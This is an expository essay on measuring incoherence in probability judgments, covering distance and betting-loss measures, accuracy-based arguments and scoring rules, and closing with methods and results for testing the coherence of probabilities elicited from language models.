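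Thimm's lists can also contain conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the train is late if it rains. One example gives A a probability of 0.6 if B is true and 0.8 if B is false. It also gives B a probability of 0.5 and A an unconditional probability of 0.2. The first three numbers imply that A has probability 0.7. The smallest change that makes the list consistent raises A from 0.2 to 0.7, so the inconsistency is 0.5.

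Conditional probabilities weaken the link between distance and guaranteed betting loss. Suppose an agent gives 0.8 to rain, 0.2 to no rain, 0.4 to "rain and a late train" and 0.4 to "rain and a punctual train". These are coherent and imply that the train has a 0.5 chance of being late if it rains, but the agent puts that chance at 0.4. Thimm's method measures the incoherence as 0.1, the change needed to raise the conditional probability from 0.4 to 0.5. De Bona and Staffel, who use these numbers in an example, calculate a guaranteed loss of only 0.08. A bet on the train being late if it rains is called off if it stays dry, so the error costs the agent money only if it rains, which has probability 0.8.

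A measure by the computer scientist Nico Potyka gives the matching figure. If the agent's probability for A given E is *c*, Potyka's measure takes the difference between P(A and E) and *c* × P(E), where P is a coherent probability function. Here that is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. The measure is the sum of the absolute differences for all the agent's statements, using the P that makes this sum smallest. For unconditional probabilities, it is again the sum distance.

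De Bona's thesis summary, *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, which has the same title as Thimm's paper, reports that AI researchers had ignored the betting measures from statistics and philosophy. Critics had also complained that distances were purely geometrical, with no meaningful interpretation. The equivalence gives the sum and largest-gap distances an interpretation as amounts of money. It also means that researchers can compute the corresponding betting measures with the efficient methods they already had for those distances.

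### Three properties that no measure can combine

Thimm lists properties that a good measure should have. Three of them matter most here.

Consistency requires a measure to give a consistent list a score of zero and an inconsistent list a positive score. For example, reports of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain must score zero, while 0.6 and 0.5 must score above zero.

Independence requires the score to stay the same when one adds a statement that plays no part in any conflict. If the reports on rain are 0.6 and 0.5, adding 0.3 for a late train should not change the score. Thimm makes this precise with minimal inconsistent sets, which are inconsistent sets that become consistent if one removes any single statement. The requirement applies to free statements, which are those that belong to no such set.

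Continuity requires that small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the score. If the model raises "not A" from 0.5 to 0.501, the sum distance rises from 0.2 to 0.201. The rate of loss is not continuous because it jumps at zero.

Each requirement sounds harmless, and Thimm stated that the adjustment measure satisfies all three. De Bona and Finger proved that no measure can. An example that De Bona gives, with named symptoms added here, makes the reason clear. Doctors make three statements about patients with a certain disease:

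- At least 60% have a fever and a cough.
- At least 50% have a fever without a cough.
- At most 80% have a fever.

The two minimum figures conflict, because together they imply that at least 110% of patients have a fever. The 80% cap is consistent with either minimum alone, so the two minimums form the only minimal inconsistent set, and the cap is free. By independence, the full list must have the same score as the two minimums without the cap.

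Now lower the 60% gradually to 50%. The two minimums become consistent when both are 50%, so by consistency and continuity their score must shrink to zero. The full list must have the same score as the minimums until then, so its score must also approach zero. But when both minimums are 50%, they imply that every patient has a fever, which contradicts the 80% cap. The full list is still inconsistent and must have a positive score, so its score jumps and continuity fails.

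Thimm's measure fails independence on this example. The two original minimums sum to 1.1 and need a total adjustment of 0.1, but the full list needs 0.3 because the cap allows a sum of only 0.8.

De Bona and Finger weaken independence but keep consistency and continuity. They call a set of statements an inescapable conflict if relaxing its bounds can turn it into a minimal inconsistent set. The three medical statements are an inescapable conflict because relaxing 60% to 50% makes them a minimal inconsistent set. The weaker form of independence says that the score may rise when a statement is added if that statement belongs to an inescapable conflict. De Bona and Finger showed that some measures satisfy all three properties.

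This seems like the right property to weaken. Suppose a hospital invites only the two doctors who gave the minimum figures to a meeting, and they settle on 50% each. They have resolved their own disagreement but still contradict the colleague who set the cap. That colleague should have been at the meeting too.

We can also measure how much each statement contributes to the inconsistency. Thimm does this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A statement's share is the increase in inconsistency it causes when added to the statements before it, averaged over every possible order of adding them. With the sum distance, each minimum figure receives about 0.117 of the total of 0.3, and the cap receives about 0.067.

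Thimm also wants the combination of two lists with no statements in common to score at least the sum of their separate scores. The sum distance has this property, but the largest-gap distance does not. This is the swamping objection in another form.

### Counting what is coherent

A rival approach is to consider how much of a credence function is already coherent, rather than how far its numbers are from coherence. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) ranked belief functions as more or less coherent based on their coherent parts, in order to make sense of getting closer to an ideal that nobody reaches.

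The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose two people have opinions on ten unrelated propositions and their negations. Ann gives 0.501 to each proposition and 0.5 to its negation. Ben gives 0.5 to both members of nine pairs and 0.9 to both members of the tenth. Ann has no coherent pairs and Ben has nine, so Ben is more coherent on Zynda's approach. But Ann's sum distance is 0.01, while Ben's is 0.8, and Ann's largest-gap distance is also far smaller.

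Zynda knew about cases like Ann's and accepted that such a person is in one sense close to coherence. In defence, Zynda distinguished two notions of comparative coherence, one about numerical closeness and the other about how much of a person's opinion is coherent, and argued that both are worth studying.

Staffel objects that the second notion is the wrong one for judging how far someone falls short of perfect coherence, because that depends on the size of the errors as well as where they are. The objection is strong, especially given Zynda's own aim. If Ben changed his credences from 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.501 and 0.5, he would remove almost all of his incoherence but still have only nine coherent pairs, so Zynda's ranking would not count him as any closer to the ideal.

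## Choosing a measure: accuracy, usefulness for action and sensitivity to small probabilities

The measures described so far can rank two incoherent agents in opposite orders. One way to choose a measure is to ask what an agent gains by becoming less incoherent. The measure should track how much accuracy the agent loses if the gain is accuracy, or the harm from bad decisions if the gain is better decisions.

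### The nearest coherent credences are more accurate in every world

De Finetti devised a second test of coherence, which doesn't need a bettor. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, explains that he worried people might choose their prices with an opponent's opinions in mind. In the second test, each person receives a penalty equal to their total Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the truth values (1 or 0). A list of probabilities fails if some other list has a lower total in every world. De Finetti showed that a list fails if and only if it is incoherent.

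The proof is geometric. If *v* is the column of 0s and 1s for a world, the total Brier score of the reports *p* in that world is |*p* − *v*|², the squared Euclidean distance from *p* to *v*. Let *q* be the coherent assignment nearest to *p* in Euclidean distance.

1. Move a small fraction *t* of the way from *q* towards *v*. The new point is still coherent, because the coherent set is convex.
2. The squared distance from *p* to the new point is |*p* − *q*|² − 2*t*(*p* − *q*)·(*v* − *q*) + *t*²|*v* − *q*|². The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results.
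3. If (*p* − *q*)·(*v* − *q*) were positive, a small enough *t* would make this less than |*p* − *q*|², and *q* would not be the nearest point. So the product is zero or negative.
4. Expanding the Brier score gives |*p* − *v*|² = |*p* − *q*|² + |*q* − *v*|² − 2(*p* − *q*)·(*v* − *q*). By step 3, the last term can only add to the total, so |*p* − *v*|² ≥ |*p* − *q*|² + |*q* − *v*|².

Moving from *p* to *q* therefore lowers the total Brier score by at least the squared distance between them, whichever outcome occurs. For the rain and train reports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the nearest coherent assignment is 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35, and the squared distance is 0.01.

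| World | Brier score of the reports | Brier score of the nearest assignment | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 1.26 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dry, train late | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The improvement is exactly 0.01 in the three worlds to which the nearest assignment gives positive weight. It is much larger in "dry, train late", even though the assignment gives that world no weight. The score doesn't penalise the assignment for ruling that world out, because "it is dry and the train is late" is not on the list of propositions.

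The guarantee applies to total accuracy, not to the accuracy of each answer. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.55 makes that answer less accurate, but the other changes improve accuracy by more.

An agent who moves only halfway to the nearest coherent assignment still gets at least three quarters of the guaranteed improvement, or 0.0075 here. This gives an agent who can't become fully coherent a reason to become less incoherent.

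### How much accuracy an incoherent agent gives up

No other change can guarantee a larger improvement in the Brier score than the squared distance. If we average the Brier score of any list *r* over the worlds, using the weights that produce *q*, we get |*r* − *q*|² plus a term that doesn't depend on *r*. Moving from *p* to *r* therefore improves the average by |*p* − *q*|² − |*r* − *q*|², which is at most |*p* − *q*|². The improvement guaranteed in every world can't be larger than this average improvement. The same calculation shows why a coherent list passes de Finetti's test, since moving away from it always worsens the average that uses the weights producing that list.

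The squared Euclidean distance is therefore the largest guaranteed improvement in Brier score that was available to the agent. This lets us interpret it in terms of accuracy, much as we can interpret the sum and largest-gap distances in terms of money.

A less incoherent agent still isn't always more accurate. The coherent forecaster in the earlier example was wrong about everything. We can call the more incoherent of two agents worse in any respect only if we also assume that wasting more guaranteed accuracy is a greater fault. This assumption is plausible if the criticism is only about waste. Someone who turns down a free $100 makes a bigger mistake than someone who turns down a free $5, even if the first person then wins the lottery.

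### Other ways to score accuracy

The Brier score is only one way to measure accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a similar result for a broad class of scores that are proper and continuous. A score is proper, in their sense, if a person can minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their real credence. It is continuous if a small change in the report can't make the penalty jump.

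Their example is someone with a credence of 0.6. Under the Brier score, this person's expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.2425 if they exaggerate and report 0.65. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the truth value, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so this score is improper.

The plain difference also gives no reason to be coherent. Reports of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain have a total penalty of 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, the same as the coherent reports 0.55 and 0.45.

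Predd and colleagues showed that for any proper score, added up over a finite list of propositions, some coherent list beats each incoherent list in every world, and no other list does at least as well as a coherent one in every world. Their proof follows the one above but replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Write s(1, *x*) and s(0, *x*) for the penalties on a report of *x* when the proposition is true and when it is false. One then defines

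φ(*x*) = −*x* s(1, *x*) − (1 − *x*) s(0, *x*),

and the divergence from a report *x* to a probability *y* is

d(*y*, *x*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*).

This is the expected extra penalty for reporting *x* when the probability is *y*. For the Brier score, φ(*x*) = *x*² − *x*, and the divergence is (*y* − *x*)². The total divergence is the sum over all propositions. When it is finite, there is exactly one nearest coherent list, and moving to it lowers the penalty in every world by at least the total divergence.

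If a score is discontinuous, incoherent reports may have no coherent replacement that does better in every case. Schervish and colleagues consider a score that adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score whenever the report is on the wrong side of one half, with a report of exactly one half counting as a "no". Honest reports still minimize the expected penalty. Someone who gives 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its negation has a total penalty of 1.15 if the event happens and 0.95 if it doesn't. Reports of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 1 either way, and every other coherent pair has a penalty above 1.5 in one of the two cases, so no coherent pair does as well as the original reports in both. The original reports can still be faulted on accuracy, because reports of 0.55 and 0.65 have lower penalties in both cases (1.125 and 0.925), but those reports are incoherent too.

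A score can also give more weight to some propositions than to others. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) defends such weights on the ground that some propositions are more important to know than others. If errors about rain count four times as much as errors about no rain, the nearest coherent credences to 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are 0.58 and 0.42, instead of the 0.55 and 0.45 that equal weights give. An accuracy argument therefore determines a single measure only after someone has chosen a score and decided how much each proposition matters.

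### Not every move towards coherence improves accuracy

De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that valuing accuracy is compatible with valuing lower incoherence, though not equivalent to it, for suitable pairs of accuracy and incoherence measures. With such a pair, some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, but others may not.

The rain and train reports show why it matters which of the nearest coherent assignments is chosen. By sum distance, no coherent assignment is nearer to the reports than 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But moving to it would worsen the Brier score by 0.04 in three of the four worlds and improve it only if it rained and the train was on time. The assignment 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35 is equally near by sum distance, and moving to it would improve the Brier score in all four worlds.

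De Bona and Staffel point out in their work on updating that no proper score has the sum distance as its divergence. An agent who uses the sum distance to choose a repair may therefore need a second criterion to break ties. They also show that when the propositions form a partition, some assignment nearest by sum distance is also the nearest by the divergence of whichever additive proper score the agent prefers. This is not guaranteed in general when the propositions don't form a partition.

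De Bona and Staffel suggest that if a measure of incoherence conflicts with every reasonable measure of accuracy, this could count as evidence against it. The argument is persuasive if the measure is meant to guide improvement, but less so if a tester only wants to know how much a bettor could win.

### Betting loss and good decisions

Konek argues that betting loss is a poor guide to how well credences help people act, though one might defend it on that practical ground. Conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters may both be coherent, and so equally safe from a Dutch book, but nobody would want to act on the conspiracy theorists' credences.

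Konek's main example is Joshua, who gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails although he knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose Joshua has to choose between option F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. G is better for anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3, and at the true chance its expected payoff is 4.6, compared with 3.8 for F.

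If Joshua uses his credence in heads, he chooses G. If he uses his credence in tails, he treats heads as 80% likely and chooses F. After he moves to 0.5 and 0.5, he chooses F either way. Bettors can no longer exploit him, but he has lost the credence in heads that led him to G, the better option. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 would leave him open to a small Dutch book, but judged by the known chances, he would do at least as well with them as with 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options.

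The problem in this example extends beyond betting loss. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 also improves Joshua's Brier score, from 0.68 to 0.5, however the coin lands. The repair goes wrong because it ignores the chance of heads, which Joshua knows. Any repair calculated from his credences alone would have the same flaw. De Bona and Staffel accept a limit of this kind. They say that an agent who discovers which error caused the incoherence should correct that error, even if a different repair would be nearer.

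Konek's positive proposal is to use proper scores to measure practical value as well as accuracy. Imagine being offered a $1 bet on a proposition at a price of *t*, which you accept if your credence *x* is above *t*. If the proposition is true and *x* is below *t*, you miss a gain of 1 − *t*. If it is false and *x* is above *t*, you lose *t*. Now average these mistakes over all the prices you might face, giving each price a weight m(*t*). The average loss is

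- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) m(*t*) d*t* if the proposition is true
- ∫₀ˣ *t* m(*t*) d*t* if it is false.

Under fairly weak assumptions, every average of this kind is a proper score. Equal weight on all prices, m(*t*) = 2, produces the Brier score. The weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is much larger near 0 and 1, produces the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Other choices between two options work the same way, because each has a threshold at which the better option changes.

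This is a better account of practical value than betting loss, because it counts the bad decisions that credences would lead to even if no one tries to exploit them. But it makes the measure depend on the decisions an agent expects to face, which vary by situation. It also covers only choices between two options.

If accuracy and practical value call for different scores, there may be no small change in credences that is guaranteed to improve both. With credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, some small change is guaranteed to improve both the Brier score and the log score, but none is guaranteed to improve both the log score and the spherical score, another proper score. Konek therefore assumes that the scores for accuracy and practical value are sufficiently similar, but doesn't defend that assumption, and proves the result only for one proposition and its negation.

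### Can a coin toss change who is more incoherent?

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects to ranking agents by incoherence at all. The objection rests on a principle called comparative consistency. Suppose one agent is less incoherent than another, and both then learn the same fact and update their credences properly. The first should not end up more incoherent than the second, because neither did anything wrong in updating.

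Babic's two agents, A and B, don't know θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Each spreads credence over the possible values of θ, and a coherent spread totals 1. A's credence at each θ is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite total. B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which totals π, so B starts out less incoherent. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their credence at each θ by the probability of the result given that θ, without rescaling the total to 1.

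| | A's total | B's total | Less incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π | B |
| After tails | infinite | π/2 | B |
| After heads | 1 | π/2 | A |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B by luck. Babic concludes that comparisons of incoherence can mislead, and that what matters is whether one can rescale an agent's credences to sum to 1 at all.

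The weak point is the decision not to rescale. A coherent agent who spreads credence evenly over θ starts with a total of 1, but updating on heads without rescaling leaves a total of only 1/2. This makes a coherent agent incoherent, which suggests that the fault lies in the updating method and not in the measure. Babic replies that rescaling loses nothing for someone who cares only about full coherence, but erases the differences that someone interested in degrees of incoherence wants to compare.

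Unlike Babic, De Bona and Staffel keep the idea that less incoherence is better, and they use it to work out how an incoherent agent should update. Their rule, tolerant conditionalization, is that an agent's plans for responding to new evidence should not increase the guaranteed betting loss.

They give the example of Jane and Clara, retold here with the rain and the train. Both give a credence of 0.4 to "rain and a late train", 0.4 to "rain and a punctual train", 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain. Their neutral/max loss is 0.1, because the first two credences sum to 0.8 when they should sum to their credence in rain, 0.9. Jane plans to give the late train a credence of 0.5 if it rains, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Jane's plan adds nothing to the loss, while Clara's raises it to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would satisfy the rule.

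An agent who follows the rule becomes coherent after learning the new fact, so a coin toss can't reverse a ranking between two such agents. This answers Babic's example but, as Babic predicted, nothing is left to rank after the update. De Bona and Staffel can still compare the agents' starting credences and their plans. They present the rule as a description of good updates, not of what people do, so it leaves open how to compare agents who update badly. The dispute matters less when a tester compares answers that agents gave at one time from the same information.

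### Small probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.001 to "the dam fails tomorrow" and 0.01 to "an earthquake makes the dam fail tomorrow". The second proposition entails the first, but the forecaster has made it ten times as probable. The sum distance is only 0.009. A forecaster who gave 0.5 and 0.509 to two propositions related in the same way would get the same score, although most people would consider that error trivial.

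Errors among small probabilities are larger on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale. The odds of a proposition are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about ten, as does going from 0.5 to 0.91, so the two steps are the same size on the log-odds scale. The table compares two forecasters who make these errors. Each gives the higher probability to the proposition that entails the other.

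| | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Guaranteed improvement in Brier score | 0.00004 | 0.084 |
| Guaranteed improvement in log score | 0.0047 | 0.24 |

The second error is about two thousand times as serious as the first under the Brier score, but only about fifty times as serious under the log score. The two scores also lead to different repairs for the dam forecasts. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent assignment gives both propositions 0.0055, which is halfway between the reported probabilities. Under the log score, it gives both about 0.0032, which is halfway between the log-odds of the reported probabilities when converted back to a probability.

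Konek's weights explain the difference. Suppose the dam's owner can pay $5,000 to avoid a loss of $1 million if the dam fails. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above a threshold of 0.005, so the owner should pay with a credence of 0.01 but not with one of 0.001. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so the range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets less than 1% of the weight. The log score's weight is even on the log-odds scale, so that range counts as much as the range from 0.5 to 0.91. The log score is therefore the better choice for forecasts of rare disasters, though the Brier score is usually adequate for everyday questions with probabilities nearer the middle.

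The log-odds scale also has drawbacks. Reports of exactly 0 and 1 are infinitely far from all others, so a forecaster who rounds 0.004 to 0 may appear infinitely incoherent. The nearest coherent point in log-odds matches the log score's repair for the dam forecasts, but the two don't always match. In a partition with three members, moving to the nearest point in log-odds can make the log score worse in some worlds.

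### The measures compared

The table pairs each betting loss with the distance that equals it. "Comparable" means scores from event sets of different sizes can reasonably be compared without adjustment.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Unique nearest point? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-gap distance (neutral/sum loss) | The worst fault, per dollar staked | Lesser faults elsewhere and some partial repairs | No | Roughly, though longer tests give more chances for a large error |
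| Sum distance (neutral/max loss) | The total correction needed | Whether a repair improves accuracy in every world | No | No, it grows as faults accumulate |
| Squared Euclidean distance | The guaranteed improvement in Brier score | Large relative errors among small probabilities | Yes | No, it grows as faults accumulate |
| Log-score divergence | The guaranteed improvement in log score, with more weight on small probabilities | Differences between agents whose reports of 0 or 1 make it infinite | Yes, when finite | No, it grows as faults accumulate |
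| Euclidean distance in log-odds | Relative errors, even between very small probabilities | Whether a repair improves accuracy, and any report of exactly 0 or 1 | Not always | No, it grows as faults accumulate |

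## Asking a language model for probabilities

To measure a language model's incoherence, a tester first has to get the model to give probabilities for a set of propositions. The tester chooses the propositions, whether to ask about them together or separately, how to obtain each number, the wording of the rest of the prompt (the text the model receives), and how often to repeat each question. These choices greatly affect the result. On the same 14 propositions, one model was almost perfectly coherent with one prompt and about ten times as incoherent as usual with another.

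### Choosing the propositions

A coherence test needs propositions whose logical relations are certain. If the tester wrongly assumes that one proposition entails another, a coherent model will look incoherent. To prevent this, Andrews suggests starting from a list of outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, such as the combinations of rain or no rain in Boston and New York. Each event is defined as a set of those outcomes, and the 0s and 1s in the matrix *M* follow from the definitions.

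Andrews and Sarkar did this with stock returns. They divided a stock's return on the next trading day by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days, then split the possible results into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each range includes its lower edge but not its upper one. Combining the ranges gives 16 events, and removing the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14. The negation of each remaining event is also on the list.

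Tests with more natural questions often take the logical relations from an existing dataset, which is riskier. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used two-step questions like "Who is the mayor of the city where this painter was born?" They also asked the second step alone, with the correct city filled in. They assumed that a coherent model is never more confident about the full question than about the second step, and found that a Qwen model broke this rule on 31% of the questions.

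But suppose a model is almost sure, wrongly, that the painter was born in London, and knows who the mayor of London is. It will be confident about the full question, yet it may not know who runs the small town where the painter was really born. This isn't incoherent, because the second-step question includes a fact the model didn't have. Some of the 31% may therefore be factual mistakes rather than incoherence.

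### Fifteen models and 14 questions

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave them 100 "stock-days". Their prompt described the model as a probabilistic forecaster, listed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event to four decimal places. They asked each question in a new conversation. Including the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

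GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, was the most coherent of the 15 models. Its mean neutral/sum loss was 0.0021, and its loss was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean loss of 0.199. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 fell in between. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking reflects those settings as well as the models.

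The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 0.5 to everything. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different losses, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. The differences in accuracy are probably small because nobody can predict the next day's return very well, so even an excellent forecaster gains little accuracy, whereas any forecaster can be perfectly coherent. The two rankings still largely agreed (the rank correlation, given earlier, was 0.91).

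In the earlier example of two narrow ranges and a wide one, each bet pays 33.33 cents if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys the two narrow bets for a total of 26.11 cents and sells the wide one for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor wins 33.33 cents on one narrow bet and owes the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 1.11 cents.

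These three bets were the best available against all 14 answers, and they put no stake on the other 11 events. Smaller errors among those 11 would not have changed the score, so the swamping objection applies to every loss in the study. The neutral/max loss would also have been a fair comparison, since all the models answered the same 14 questions, and one could calculate it from the same answers.

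### What random answers would score

A loss of 0.199 can be compared with the loss from random answers. Suppose someone answers two questions, about p and not-p, with independent random numbers *U* and *V*, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their sum misses 1 by |*U* − (1 − *V*)|. Since 1 − *V* is also uniform, this is the distance between two independent random points on a line of length 1, which averages 1/3. Splitting the correction equally between the two answers halves this, so the expected largest-gap distance is 1/6, or about 0.167.

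The chance baseline of 1/6 is for a single pair of an event and its negation. Mistral Small 3.2 did worse than that, but the stock test contains seven such pairs, so its chance baseline is higher. The sum of one random pair misses 1 by at most *d* with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)², and the probability that all seven do is the seventh power of this. The worst of the seven therefore misses by 0.68 on average. Half of that gives an average loss of 0.34, and the other logical relations among the events can only raise it.

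Answering 0.5 to every question is another useful baseline. It is coherent for p and not-p, but it gives the four ranges in the stock test a total probability of 2. A bettor who stakes 25 cents against each range is then sure to make 25 cents.

| Answers to the 14 questions | Neutral/sum loss |
|---|---|
| Coherent forecast, rounded to four decimal places | At most 0.00005 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0021 on average |
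| Coherent forecast, rounded to whole percentages | At most 0.005 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.199 on average |
| 0.5 for every event | 0.25 |
| Random numbers | At least 0.34 on average |

Mistral Small 3.2 was therefore much more coherent than random answers but only slightly more coherent than always answering 0.5. The table also shows why Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places. If the models had answered in whole percentages, rounding alone could have produced a larger loss than GPT-OSS-120B's.

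### Events with more logical links

Andrews and Sarkar next tested whether richer logical relations lead to more incoherence. They showed GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each, plus 16 about both, such as whether both returns would be below −1. When they combined the two lists of 14 without the joint questions, the loss was the larger of the two separate losses, another instance of swamping. Adding the joint questions raised the mean loss by 0.0024, more than the model's entire loss in the main experiment. Joint questions about several days also raised the loss.

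Adding questions can never lower this measure, so some increase was expected. To separate the effect of logical links from that of length, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of eight events. Every list contained the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In a "linked" list, the joint events split one of stock A's ranges according to what stock B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" list, each joint event belonged to a different range, so this constraint did not apply. The mean loss was about 0.001 higher for the linked lists, and about 0.002 higher in a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks.

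The linked lists would probably have scored worse even with equally good answers, because an error of a given size worsens the score more when the answers have to satisfy an exact sum.

### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the amount that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its negation also reduced the loss, but pairing largely unrelated events increased it.

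Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about real future events, such as whether a film will score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested the sum rule for partitions, monotonicity, and the rule that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, with ten scenarios for each rule. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. Within a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but lack a single set of probabilities that persists across conversations.

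That may be right, but the single-chat result is weak evidence about the model's estimates. If the chat already contains the model's answer of 0.6 for rain, the model can get 0.4 for "no rain" by subtraction. The two answers will then cohere even if the model would give rain a different probability when asked again in a new chat.

Answers can also become more coherent while fitting the evidence less well. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) gave six models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, without step-by-step reasoning. Heights given together in one answer formed a more coherent curve than heights given separately, but that curve was less faithful to the original points and matched the stated type of curve less often. Lei and Cooper think errors in the early values carried over into the later ones.

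Separate conversations are therefore the better test of forecasts that people will ask for separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that forecasting systems usually ask a language model about each event independently, and that nothing keeps the answers consistent. Someone who only wants a usable set of forecasts can ask for them all at once, as long as they also check the answers against the evidence.

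### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for one, which works with any model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well a stated probability predicts a model's other answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and put every case to a range of models in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. They then tried to predict each answer from the others. For the best models, one stated probability predicted an answer over 90% as well as all the other answers together did. For weak models, it predicted much less well.

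A tester can also use the probabilities that the model computes for the next token (a word or word-fragment). The tester asks whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". This needs only one run and avoids rounding, but companies often reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), only the top five were available, and the analysis excluded cases where the valid answers among them had a total probability below 0.90. Some models write numbers digit by digit, so the probability of "23" is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability that "3" comes next.

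Stated and token probabilities seem to give broadly similar results. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on 191 difficult science questions put to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and finds similar overall trends, though the token probabilities varied more.

For open-ended questions, one can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. Matta and colleagues collected 16 answers per question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. They compared these frequencies with the confidence the model stated in each of its answers, and with the probability it gave the token "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The stated confidences and token probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mostly close to 1.

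A model can pass some coherence tests simply by always stating a confidence close to 1. If every confidence is 1, the confidence in a two-step answer equals the product of the confidences in its steps, and no answer gets a higher probability than something it entails. But the same model fails badly on competing answers to one question, whose probabilities should sum to 1. Across 1,500 factual questions, the sum of the stated confidences differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

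Frequencies always sum to 1, so they pass this last test automatically. They may also misrepresent how confident the model is. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely, and has to answer "rain" or "dry", may sensibly answer "rain" every time. Counting answers would then give rain a probability of 1. Token probabilities can also pass a test automatically, because dividing the probabilities of "True" and "False" by their total makes them sum to 1. Testing the rule for negation requires asking about "it does not rain" as a separate statement.

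### Reading probabilities from internal states

A probe is a formula that turns a network's internal states (the numbers inside it) into a probability. Probes don't depend on the wording of the model's output, but they require access to the internal states and a set of labelled statements to fit the formula.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) probed 12 models with statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, for which "true" and "false" both seem wrong. The probe therefore gave each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither, which sum to 1.

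They also probed conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are two of the statements. In the logic they used, such a sentence is neither true nor false if x is false. Otherwise it has the same value as P. Two statements with three possible values each produce nine worlds. The probe supplies nine numbers (three each for P, x and the conditional), and these are coherent if a single distribution over the nine worlds yields them all. Write T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither. The numbers are coherent exactly when

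- T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)
- F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)
- F(x) ≤ N(given x, P)
- N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x).

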